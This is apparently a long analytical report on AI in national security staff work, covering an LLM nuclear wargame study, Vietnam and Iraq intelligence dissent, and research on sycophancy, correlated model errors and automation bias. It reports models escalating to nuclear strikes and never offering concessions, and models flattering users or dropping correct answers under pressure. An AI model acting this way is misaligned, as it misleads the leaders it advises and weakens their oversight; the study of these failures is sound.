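Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. The ladder also had eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game. Nuclear threats did not often make opponents back down. The other side de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions.

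Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In open-ended games it rarely used tactical nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models, but it used these weapons in every game with a deadline. A ministry that had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other details.

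The study's best evidence on how well the models judge intentions is their predictions of opponents' moves. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but the worst errors came when they mattered most. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with a turn to spare and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out earlier threats as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then jumped to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but predicted restraint anyway and lost.

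GPT-5.2 made a different mistake about Claude, whose actions usually matched its announcements at low levels of conflict but went beyond them once the stakes rose. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne calls the error projection, meaning that GPT-5.2 assumed Claude shared its preference for consistency when Claude was deliberately going beyond its announcements. Human analysts make this mistake too, but no people played the games, so the results can't show whether humans or models make it more often.

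They are also a poor guide to how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. The models played leaders of invented states, in contests that always ended with a winner, and no human official could reject their choices. A real adviser faces a leader with his own preferences, and a model that tends to agree with its user might reinforce a leader's caution as readily as his aggression.

Still, Payne's models were given ways to back down and never chose one, even when they were losing. A staff officer preparing options for a president should include such choices, even unattractive ones. A model asked to list every option might well include a concession, but a model asked for its single best recommendation might never offer one, and a president who saw only that recommendation would not know that a concession had been left out.

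### Does automation need a stable problem?

Lindsay gives a general reason to expect AI to do well at some of these tasks and badly at others. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easy. He defines prediction broadly as filling in missing information, which includes translating a text or labelling an image. Judgement means deciding which outcomes are worth having. Software might estimate the chance that a neighbour will protest about the radars, but somebody still has to decide how much protest the sale is worth.

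AI predictions are useful only to an organisation that has good data and has decided what it wants. In business, shared standards, laws and routines help to provide both. In war, data is less reliable because enemies lie and conditions change, and judgement is harder because people disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay borrows a list of eight conditions that favour machine learning, and war meets few of them. The conditions include plentiful past examples, clear feedback, tolerance for error and a problem that changes slowly.

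He names logistics, administration and intelligence analysis among the most promising uses of military AI, because bureaucratic routine shields them from the chaos of battle. But he expects even these jobs to need constant human judgement and repair, so militaries that rely on AI will depend on people more. He cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on an automated American missile defence. Parnas pointed out that military software became reliable only after programmers fixed it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, and a nuclear war lasting under 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes.

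The newest forecasting results are evidence against part of this argument. Lindsay wrote in 2023, when he could treat AI as a set of narrow prediction tools that needed many examples of the same problem. Today's systems answer questions about one-off events that no training set contains, which suggests that the conditions he lists are less strict than they seemed. The 18th Airborne Corps's much smaller targeting cell also seems to conflict with his claim that automation makes armies more reliant on people, though that result came from an exercise, the kind of stable setting he thinks suits AI.

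Forecasting tournaments are stable settings too. Before a bot begins, people have chosen a question worth asking, defined its terms, set a deadline and agreed how to score the answer. Much of an analyst's work is doing those things. A weaker version of Lindsay's argument therefore still holds, in which AI can handle new events only after someone has turned them into well-defined questions. Mantic's co-founder says that advanced models can now write their own questions about the future. If those are the questions a good analyst would have asked, even the weaker version will be hard to defend.

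### Can AI prevent strategic surprise?

Brenner argues that no computer can eliminate strategic surprise. Data is missing because secretive states such as North Korea remain hard to observe, and a system trained on the past tends to expect more of the same. Before the Cuban missile crisis, American U-2 spy planes stayed away from Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before.

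Better software also can't make a leader listen. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. Brenner thinks even complete data and open minds would not be enough, because the future is not determined and governments react to one another's predictions. For example, a state that learns its attack is expected can change the plan.

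Forecasting scores don't refute him, because a system can do very well on average and still miss the rare event that matters most. For example, Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. This is possibly because good forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before. That method works for most questions, but it fails in the same way as the CIA's reasoning about Cuba.

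But Brenner's historical cases are all human failures. They show that surprise is hard to prevent, but not whether replacing analysts with AI would make it more common. AI might help with one of the causes he names, lack of imagination. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Software could run thousands of improbable games overnight at little cost, but officers could still ignore the results.

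## Do human bureaucracies correct bad policy or entrench it?

Human bureaucracies both correct bad policy and entrench it. Officials often notice that a policy rests on a mistake, but this rarely stops the policy. When American agencies estimated enemy strength in Vietnam in 1967 and assessed Iraq's weapons in 2002, some staff reached more accurate conclusions than the official ones and put them in writing, but the official conclusions prevailed. Any replacement for those staff should be compared with this mixed record rather than with an ideal civil service.

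### The ways staff can object

Staff can refuse an unlawful order, but most bad policy is lawful, so they usually need other ways to correct it. The most routine is competition between agencies, which the WMD Commission valued for the rival views it produces. Competition works less well when offices have to agree on one text. In the State Department's "clearance process", which works much like the review of the radar paper, offices bargain as adversaries, and fp21's *American Foreign Policy Decision-Making at the Agency Level* argues that this tends not to produce the best policy.

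A formal dissent in an intelligence estimate shows readers the disagreement, though nothing obliges them to act on it.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, lets individual diplomats send an objection past their immediate superiors to the department's policy planning staff, who have to reply. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for air strikes on Syria's government, and the Obama administration did not change its policy. Dissenters can also be wrong, and people still argue about whether these diplomats were right.

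Inspectors general investigate complaints from inside an agency. They are well placed to uncover fraud or a falsified report, but a policy can be disastrous without anyone breaking a rule.

Leaks bypass the hierarchy. In June 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had a small staff compile a secret history of the Vietnam War, later known as the Pentagon Papers. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on it, gave it to the press in 1971. The public learned how long officials had doubted their own strategy, but by then American combat troops had been in Vietnam for six years.

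An official can also resign. John McCone, who ran the CIA, disagreed with President Lyndon Johnson over military tactics in Vietnam. According to *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a declassified history by Ford, a former CIA officer, McCone criticised the new course directly to Johnson in April 1965, put his case in a letter and left. Johnson still expanded the war, with one fewer critic among his advisers.

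Delay is harder to see because, from outside, it looks the same as ordinary slowness. An action officer who thinks the radar sale is a mistake can ask for another legal review or a new cost estimate and hope that the minister loses interest. The same tactic can block a good policy just as easily.

Turnover brings in people who don't have to defend old decisions. Clark Clifford, who replaced Robert McNamara as defense secretary in early 1968, reviewed the Vietnam War and turned against sending more troops. But turnover also removes the people who remember why earlier policies failed.

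### How an estimate became more optimistic

All these methods depend on somebody reading the objection. Politicisation, the bending of intelligence judgements towards what leaders want to hear, can remove it before anyone does. Ford describes a clear example from 1963 in which nobody had to invent a fact.

In February of that year, representatives of the intelligence agencies submitted a draft estimate on South Vietnam, which the United States was helping to fight a communist insurgency. The draft said that "very great weaknesses remain" and listed poor leadership, low morale and communist agents inside the army. The CIA's own board of estimators had already softened the working-level analysts' judgements, but McCone still found the draft too pessimistic. He sent it back and told the drafters to consult the senior policymakers whose policy the estimate was meant to assess. The final version,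 in April, said that "Communist progress has been blunted and that the situation is improving".

McCone later told President Kennedy that the estimate had "indicated we could win". The situation in South Vietnam got much worse that same spring. McCone had been a pessimist only months earlier and became one again before he resigned, so weakness and a wish to please his superiors don't fully explain what he did. The review process gave him a respectable way to please them, because any layer of review that can catch a mistake can also soften a warning.

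### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

By 1967 American officials disagreed about how many enemies they were fighting in Vietnam. Regular communist units were fairly easy to count. The dispute was over irregulars, such as guerrillas and village militias. The American military command in Saigon estimated that there were 100,000 to 120,000 of them, while the CIA's estimators thought there were probably 250,000 to 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who had studied the question in Vietnam and read many raw reports, thought the enemy's total strength was about double what the command estimated.

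| Whose count | Date | Total enemy strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Adams | December 1966 | 600,000 |
| Military command | May 1967 | 292,000 |
| CIA, in a reply to the State Department | May 1967 | About 500,000, possibly more |
| Command's deputy, if village self-defence forces were included | August 1967 | 420,000 to 431,000 |
| Final intelligence estimate | Late 1967 | 208,000, with some irregulars left uncounted |

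Ford shows that many CIA officers shared Adams's general view, including George Carver, who handled Vietnam for the CIA's director, although Adams later presented himself as a lone voice. Many military analysts agreed too, according to a review on the CIA's website of Adams's biography. The head of the command's counting section privately told a CIA colleague that the figure should be much higher, but that "our hands are tied".

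General William Westmoreland, who led the command, had a defensible reason for its lower count. He didn't consider many of the irregulars to be soldiers, and he didn't want to give his troops an excuse to kill civilians. But his deputy, Creighton Abrams, gave another reason in an August 1967 cable. He wrote that the command had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion if the total suddenly jumped. The command had also predicted that enemy losses would soon exceed replacements, and a new count would have complicated that claim.

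In September Carver went to Saigon to settle the matter. He reported that Westmoreland had in effect ordered his staff not to let the estimate exceed 300,000, which made serious discussion of the evidence impossible. He then accepted the military's figures, on condition that the estimate give no number for the irregulars Adams cared about most. Adams called the deal "rug bazaar bargaining". *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong*, published by War on the Rocks, recounts that the military then revised its figures down again at the formal meetings in Washington, for no obvious reason, and got its way.

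Competition between agencies had worked up to this point. The CIA didn't answer to Westmoreland, and it could read intercepted enemy radio signals, which the command generally left out of its count. The CIA lost because the agencies wanted a single agreed number and one of them refused to change its own. The CIA could have included its figure in the text as a dissent, but its leaders chose to agree.

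At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Adams's count probably would not have prevented the surprise, although he believed it would have. The CIA's Saigon station had warned of a general offensive, and neither CIA headquarters nor senior policymakers accepted the warning. With a better count, Washington would have known how large an attack was possible, but not that one was coming.

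The slower channels came into play after the offensive. In May 1968 Adams filed a formal complaint with the CIA's inspector general, according to a declassified CIA document, and he eventually accused officials of deliberate fabrication. He went public in *Harper's* magazine in 1975. The historian Edwin Moïse notes that a court case over a CBS programme based on Adams's charges released a huge amount of evidence in 1984 and 1985. By then the evidence was useful only to historians, and the offensive had already forced Johnson's administration to reconsider the war.

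### Judging Iraq's weapons

The dissents did get into the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, but the agencies wrote it so quickly that there was little time for anyone to use delay as a check. Members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for the estimate that September, during a debate about attacking Iraq, and the agencies finished it in October. They had never produced a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to the subject before, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report.

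The agencies concluded in the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Part of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear specialists, and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought they probably were not. The Department of Energy still accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Only INR rejected that conclusion. The Air Force dissented separately about Iraqi drones.

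Formal dissent therefore worked as a procedure. INR's view appeared with the key judgments, where a busy reader was most likely to see it, and George Tenet, the CIA's director, later told The New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration. But the dissent failed to reach the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the secret version with the unclassified one the government released that October. The public text left out the dissents of the Department of Energy, the Air Force and INR, and used phrases such as "most analysts believe" instead. It also dropped the words "We assess" from some statements, so they read as facts. According to the National Security Archive (2004), the CIA did not publish the key judgments until July 2003, four months after the invasion.

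Publishing the dissents would probably not have stopped the war. None of them challenged the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so a reader who accepted every one would still have believed that Saddam Hussein was hiding an arsenal. Dissent can correct only the errors that insiders have noticed. Politicisation was also not the obvious cause it had been in 1963. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though it thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. Congress requested the estimate when the argument over war was already under way, so the estimate probably influenced that argument more than it influenced the president.

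### Glennon's double government

The legal scholar Michael Glennon thinks military and intelligence staff are the main reason policy stays the same. His *Double Government* (2014) starts from the fact that American national security policy changed little between George W. Bush and Barack Obama, two presidents with very different politics. He borrows an idea from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian writer who distinguished the parts of the British constitution that impressed the public from the parts that governed.

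The Fletcher Forum explains that in Glennon's American version, the public institutions are "Madisonian" and include the president and Congress. Behind them is a "Trumanite network" of several hundred managers in the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies, who often make the key decisions. Glennon calls presidential control "nominal" and congressional oversight "dysfunctional". He attributes this to the managers' incentives rather than to a conspiracy. For example, an official will be blamed for ending a surveillance programme if an attack follows, but will seldom face consequences for keeping a useless one going.

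*Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, from the University of Virginia, finds Glennon's theory "only partly correct", because the White House led recent policy changes on Iran, Israel and Cuba. The invasion of Iraq also fits the theory poorly, since a president chose it. Continuity between presidents is weak evidence for the theory by itself, because two presidents who face the same enemies and read the same reports may freely reach the same decision.

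Vietnam fits Glennon's account better, though only in part. Westmoreland's command was a bureaucracy protecting its own record, and it won, but the people it defeated were bureaucrats too. Whether a bureaucracy entrenches a policy can therefore depend on which office wins, and Glennon obscures that contest by describing a single network.

### Jost's evidence on institutional design

In *Bureaucracies at War*, the political scientist Tyler Jost tries to measure what determines whether bureaucracies correct bad policy or entrench it. He asks why some states keep starting international crises and losing them, and argues that it depends on the rules by which diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise the leader.

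In what he calls an integrated system, the agencies take part in the leader's deliberations and can see and challenge one another's information. In a siloed system they report upwards but can't check each other, so the leader gets plenty of advice, much of it bad. A fragmented system shuts them out of decisions, and they gradually stop looking for information that nobody will use. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025), a review of the book, mentions a fourth, "dictatorial" type, which is too rare to matter much.

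Jost classified the systems of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. He counts a crisis as a miscalculation if the state that started it failed to achieve its main strategic objectives, which has happened in more than half of the crises states have started since the Second World War. States with integrated systems were significantly less likely to start a crisis and fail than those with siloed or fragmented ones. A statistically significant difference can still be small, so the result is better evidence that design matters than of how many failures a redesign would prevent.

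Another difficulty is that leaders choose these systems, and a ruler who distrusts his officials enough to shut them out may also be more reckless. His recklessness, rather than the system, could then be causing the misjudgements. Jost's case studies help with this problem because they follow the same country as its system changes. Mao Zedong consulted his officials in a 1962 crisis with the United States and avoided serious misjudgements. By the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union he had cut them off, and he wrongly expected an ambush of Soviet troops to ease tensions.

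Jost explains Johnson's escalation in Vietnam similarly. Johnson feared disloyal officials and moved decisions from the National Security Council to informal Tuesday lunches, while repeated wargames predicted that bombing would not make North Vietnam give up. Mastro objects that such accounts treat the right information as if it had been clear at the time. Leaders also tend to fit what they hear to what they already believe. Ford's history partly supports her, since Johnson did hear serious objections, including some from McCone in person and a harsh private critique from Vice President Hubert Humphrey in February 1965.

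Consulting more officials doesn't always protect against bad policy either. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) estimated how hawkish 1,134 Cold War decision-makers were. It found that leaders became more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after accounting for the leaders' own views. Officials who share an outlook may simply make the leader more confident.

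Jost's data also concern the decision to start a crisis, while entrenchment is the failure to stop a policy already under way. Advice may work differently in the two cases, because a leader who has not yet acted can take it without admitting a mistake.

### When staff do change policy

Staff have the best chance of correcting a bad policy when a powerful person wants to know whether it is failing. In May 1962 McNamara told a reporter that "every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war". By 1966, after a year of bombing, he had doubts, and he asked the CIA for a private study of North Vietnam's will to fight. The analysts concluded that the planned American measures were unlikely to deter North Vietnam. Ford cites a historian who thinks the study had much to do with McNamara's change of mind. In April 1967 McNamara asked the CIA, a civilian agency, for its own regular counts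 of enemy forces. The staff had persuaded the defence secretary, but Johnson still made the final decisions.

It also helps if staff have their own evidence and a different boss from the people they are checking. Adams and the head of the command's counting section both thought the official figure was too low. Adams could say so for years, but the section head worked for Westmoreland and had to keep to the ceiling.

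Leaders can also accept a doubt with much less embarrassment if they hear it before their first public announcement. By the time the CIA pressed for a higher count, the command had spent years announcing progress, so accepting the count would have embarrassed it publicly.

Leaders control most of these conditions and have a reason to remove them. In Jost's account, officials who are well informed and close to decisions give better advice, but they can also more easily embarrass or even oust a leader. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 have changed their national security institutions enough to move from one of Jost's types to another, and most of them did so years after taking office. A government can therefore lose much of its ability to correct itself even if it keeps all its analysts.

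## How could replacing the staff entrench a flawed policy?

In Vietnam, some of the staff knew that the official count of the enemy was too low and put that in writing. An institution that had replaced them with AI might have had nobody who noticed. The argument that automation would entrench flawed policy has five premises:

1. Human staff supply doubt that is partly independent of the leader and of their colleagues.
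2. AI systems in the same jobs would supply less of it.
3. Leaders would trust the output of AI systems more than they trusted the staff.
4. The people who remained would gradually lose the skills to check that output.
5. Mistaken policies would therefore last longer.

The second premise has the best evidence, although it all comes from tests outside government. The evidence for the first and third is mixed. The fourth is plausible but has little documentation. The fifth is conjecture, because nobody has compared how long mistakes last in automated and human institutions. It could be false even if the other four are true, because an AI staff might catch so many more flaws at the start that fewer would persist.

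### A task that failed at every stage

In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) calls for agencies to automate much of what action officers do. He is a civilian planner at the Pentagon who has also worked in the White House and the intelligence community. He describes a task from his own career, which was to merge separate streams of operational and intelligence reports into a new decision-support tool by a fixed date. He divides staff work into five stages, and the task went wrong in all of them.

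| Stage | What went wrong | What Canter would automate | What he would leave to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The department's deputy signed the memo days before leaving office and named nobody to contact | Starting predictable tasks, and prompting executives to fill gaps in their guidance | Responsibility for the task |
| Assignment | The memo went to several wrong offices and was weeks overdue when it reached him | Almost all of it, using organisation charts and regulations | Tasks that fit no office |
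| Analysis | The idea was new and needed original, sceptical thought | Deeper research after a person has framed the problem, and a devil's advocate | Framing the problem |
| Deliverable | The plan relied on technical infrastructure that did not exist and made senior executives file burdensome reports | Drafting documents and tailoring them to their readers | Knowing what the organisation can do and afford |
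| Implementation | The plan had rigorous measures of progress but no standing body to oversee them | Requesting updates and compiling status reports | Making people care about the result |

The task "failed quickly and quietly". Canter thinks automation would have improved the assignment and the analysis but not the outcome, and that too much automation would have "digitally legitimized a bad idea". For example, software could have sent the memo to the right office within minutes, and a model could have turned it into a paper with a schedule. AI agents could then have produced polished monthly reports on the tool, even though nobody could build it.

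But Canter doesn't describe anyone who studied the proposal, found the flaw and reported it. The memo sat in the wrong offices for weeks, and the executives had a selfish reason to oppose a plan that gave them more reports to file. This friction helped stop the proposal without anyone having to identify its flaw. The danger is that an agency could remove the friction long before it had a better way to stop a bad idea, because routing and drafting are among the easiest stages to automate.

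The example therefore gives only partial support to the first premise, and no study has measured how much independent doubt staff provide. The famous dissents over Vietnam and Iraq show that it exists, but we can't infer from them how common it is, because historians pay more attention to dissenters who turned out to be right. Staff can also share a mistake, as most did about Iraq's chemical weapons.

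Canter would go further in urgent cases and let software decide which offices to leave out of the coordination. He thinks software is suited to this decision because it has no ego. He admits that handing over the decision is politically dangerous and risks "homogenized thought". He would use only older, rule-based software, because people can trace how it reached a decision.

### Would an AI staff tell leaders they are wrong?

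Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It does the most harm when the user is a leader who has already made a mistake. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every LLM tested gave people more considerations for their position than against it.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested what this kind of agreement does to a person's beliefs. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was only that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, and between rounds an AI agent based on GPT-5.1 gave them another set. For someone who has guessed "up by two", 8-10-12 seems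 to confirm the guess, while 2-8-14 shows that it is wrong. The researchers varied the agent's instructions:

| How the AI behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sets that obeyed the rule | 29.5% |
| Chose sets that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions on choosing sets | 11.8% |
| Chose sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
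| Behaved as it normally would | 5.9% |

People who used the normal model did no better than those whose model was told to confirm their guesses, and the normal model inflated their confidence about as much. The results depended on which examples people saw. Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since people who received it did slightly better than those who used the normal model.

Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. Let p(h | d₀) be the probability that a person gives to hypothesis h after the first piece of evidence, d₀. The person tells the AI which hypothesis they favour, and the AI produces a new example, d₁, that fits it. Averaged over the hypotheses people might choose and the examples the AI might produce,

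E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

A crowd of perfectly rational people would on average learn nothing, but each of them would grow surer of their first guess as they saw one example after another that fit it. This would happen even if they had no bias of their own, as long as they assumed that the AI had chosen its examples without regard to their guess.

In the radar example, suppose the minister believes the neighbouring country will tolerate the sale and asks an AI system for precedents. It finds five genuine earlier sales that the neighbour accepted, which makes the minister more confident. An officer on the regional desk might have mentioned a sixth sale, after which the neighbour closed the border.

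Agencies could tell their models to look for evidence against the leader's view. The experiment suggests that this would help, but random examples helped participants about twice as much as deliberately contrary ones. A model that starts from the leader's theory and argues against it may therefore be a poorer check than a colleague who reads the incoming reports without knowing what the leader thinks. However, the participants were members of the public who spent about five minutes on a puzzle, so the effect on trained analysts could be much smaller.

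Models also give way under pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, and all became less accurate when pressured to accept something false. Most of the answers they changed went from right to wrong. Letting them revise their work restored only some of the lost accuracy. OpenAI's o3 gave way in 18 percent of cases and its GPT-4.1 in 13 percent, but GPT-4.1 had accepted so much at the start that it had little left to concede. An agency that tested only for changed answers could wrongly conclude that such a model resists pressure.

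Newer models may be less sycophantic. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 a mean sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than Opus 5's 1.77. In both cases, Anthropic was measuring its own models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared models by release date and found no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

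One finding from the same study weakens the argument. Its researchers built chatbots more sycophantic than any ordinary model they tested, and even these did not polarise people's choices. An agreeable adviser may therefore make leaders surer of a decision without making it more extreme. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that researchers measure sycophancy in five different ways and don't test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

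The larger gap is that none of this research compares models with human subordinates. The second premise is that AI would raise fewer doubts than the staff it replaced, but staff also flatter their superiors or keep their doubts private, as some of Westmoreland's did in Saigon. Models agree with their users too often, but nobody knows whether they do it more than officers seeking promotion.

### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

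An agency that replaced several human reviewers with several AI systems would lose the protection of having more than one opinion if the systems all made the same mistakes. With this kind of correlated error, each extra reviewer would add little.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In a dataset covering 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In another covering 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

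Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models built on the same architecture, so buying from different suppliers would help somewhat. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If an agency bought the best model from each leading company, its AI reviewers could fail on the same cases more often than a group of weaker models would, though they would fail less often overall.

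Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models' answers tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. If one AI system drafts an assessment and another reviews it, the reviewer is most likely to miss the mistakes that it would have made too.

Researchers can estimate how many independent opinions a panel is really worth. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together, the effective number of reviewers is

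n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten LLMs acting as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, which makes its nine judges worth only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the test's items, about 5 percent, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The formula for the equivalent number of independent judges has a limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation, so at 0.39 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three.

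Taking a majority vote among AI models can produce worse answers than relying on the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to a set of models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer. Human agencies passed over the CIA's better count of the enemy in Vietnam in much the same way.

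These results are strong evidence that a group of AI reviewers gives fewer independent opinions than it has members. But there is no equivalent measurement for people who have read the same reports, attended the same staff colleges and worked for the same boss. Most of the tests also had a known answer, so it is an open question whether models agree as closely about an adversary's intentions, where nobody can check the answers.

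### How much would five reviewers catch?

A toy example with invented numbers shows why the comparison with people matters. Suppose five people review a draft policy that has a serious flaw, and each has a 20 percent chance of catching it, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so at least one catches it about 67 percent of the time.

Now suppose five copies of one model replace these people, and each copy catches the flaw 40 percent of the time, twice as often as each person did. If the copies always agree, four of them add nothing, and the panel catches the flaw 40 percent of the time, less often than the human panel did.

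Real people are not fully independent, however, and AI systems do not always agree. A simple formula covers the cases in between:

P = r·p + (1 − r)(1 − (1 − p)⁵)

Here p is the chance that one reviewer catches the flaw, r is the chance that all five share one judgement, and P is the chance that the panel catches it.

| Panel of five | Each reviewer's chance (p) | Chance of one shared judgement (r) | Panel's chance (P) |
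|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent people | 20% | 0 | 67% |
| Copies of one model that always agree | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| People who often think alike | 20% | 0.5 | 44% |
| AI systems that usually think alike | 40% | 0.8 | 50% |

In the last two rows, which are more realistic, the AI panel does slightly better. With p at 40 percent, it does worse than the people only if r is above about 0.93. With r at 0.8, it does better as long as each system catches the flaw at least a third of the time. The argument about entrenchment therefore depends on how good and how independent each kind of reviewer is, and nobody has measured either for staff officers or the systems that might replace them. The published figures can't substitute for those measurements. For example, the 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found is the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which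 is different from r.

The formula shows the value of keeping somebody who thinks differently. Doubling the AI panel from five systems to ten raises its chance of catching the flaw only from 50 to 52 percent. Adding one person to the original five raises it to 60 percent, even if that person has only a 20 percent chance, provided their judgement is independent of the machines. A ministry that compared individual performance would dismiss this person, because each AI system is twice as likely to catch the flaw. Leaving offices out of the coordination lowers the chance of catching it. If the human panel in the third row shrinks from five people to three, its chance drops from 44 to 34 percent.

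Two simplifications make large panels look more effective than they are. The formula counts a flaw as caught once any reviewer sees it, but leaders can ignore a lone objection. It also leaves out false alarms. A model that objected to every draft would catch every flaw, but officials would soon stop reading its objections.

### Would leaders trust AI more than their staff?

The extra person helps only if they judge independently of the machine. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make them doubt it, could remove that independence.

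Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from its shape whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those who knew most. A little knowledge of AI seems to have made the middle group overconfident in it.

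The third premise is that people trust AI more than human advisers, and the survey results on this were mixed. People followed an AI adviser more readily than a human one when told the adviser was still in training, but less readily when told it had been extensively tested.

The most direct evidence about soldiers counts against the premise. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

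| Easier aircraft, AI adviser | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which people followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which people did not switch after correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about as likely to change their answer for an AI as for a human analyst. They were nearly twice as likely to change it if the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it. Judging by the last row, people ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, though some may simply have felt sure of their first answer.

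This result calls for some caution because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had seen much more of AI. Participants could also check the aircraft against a guide, but a minister who reads that a foreign general is bluffing has no such guide. The experiment also did not measure what people miss when a machine omits information, which is the risk when software selects the intercepted calls a linguist hears.

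Better AI could also make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A very reliable model would make fewer mistakes, but the staff might be less likely to catch the ones it did make.

Rules can have the same effect as individual bias. If an agency's procedures tell staff to accept a model's output above a certain confidence level, a careful officer who follows them will pass on the model's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues think this describes the Israeli army's Lavender system better than early reports did. Those reports said operators had only seconds to decide, which Kahn and colleagues consider probably wrong. In their account, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

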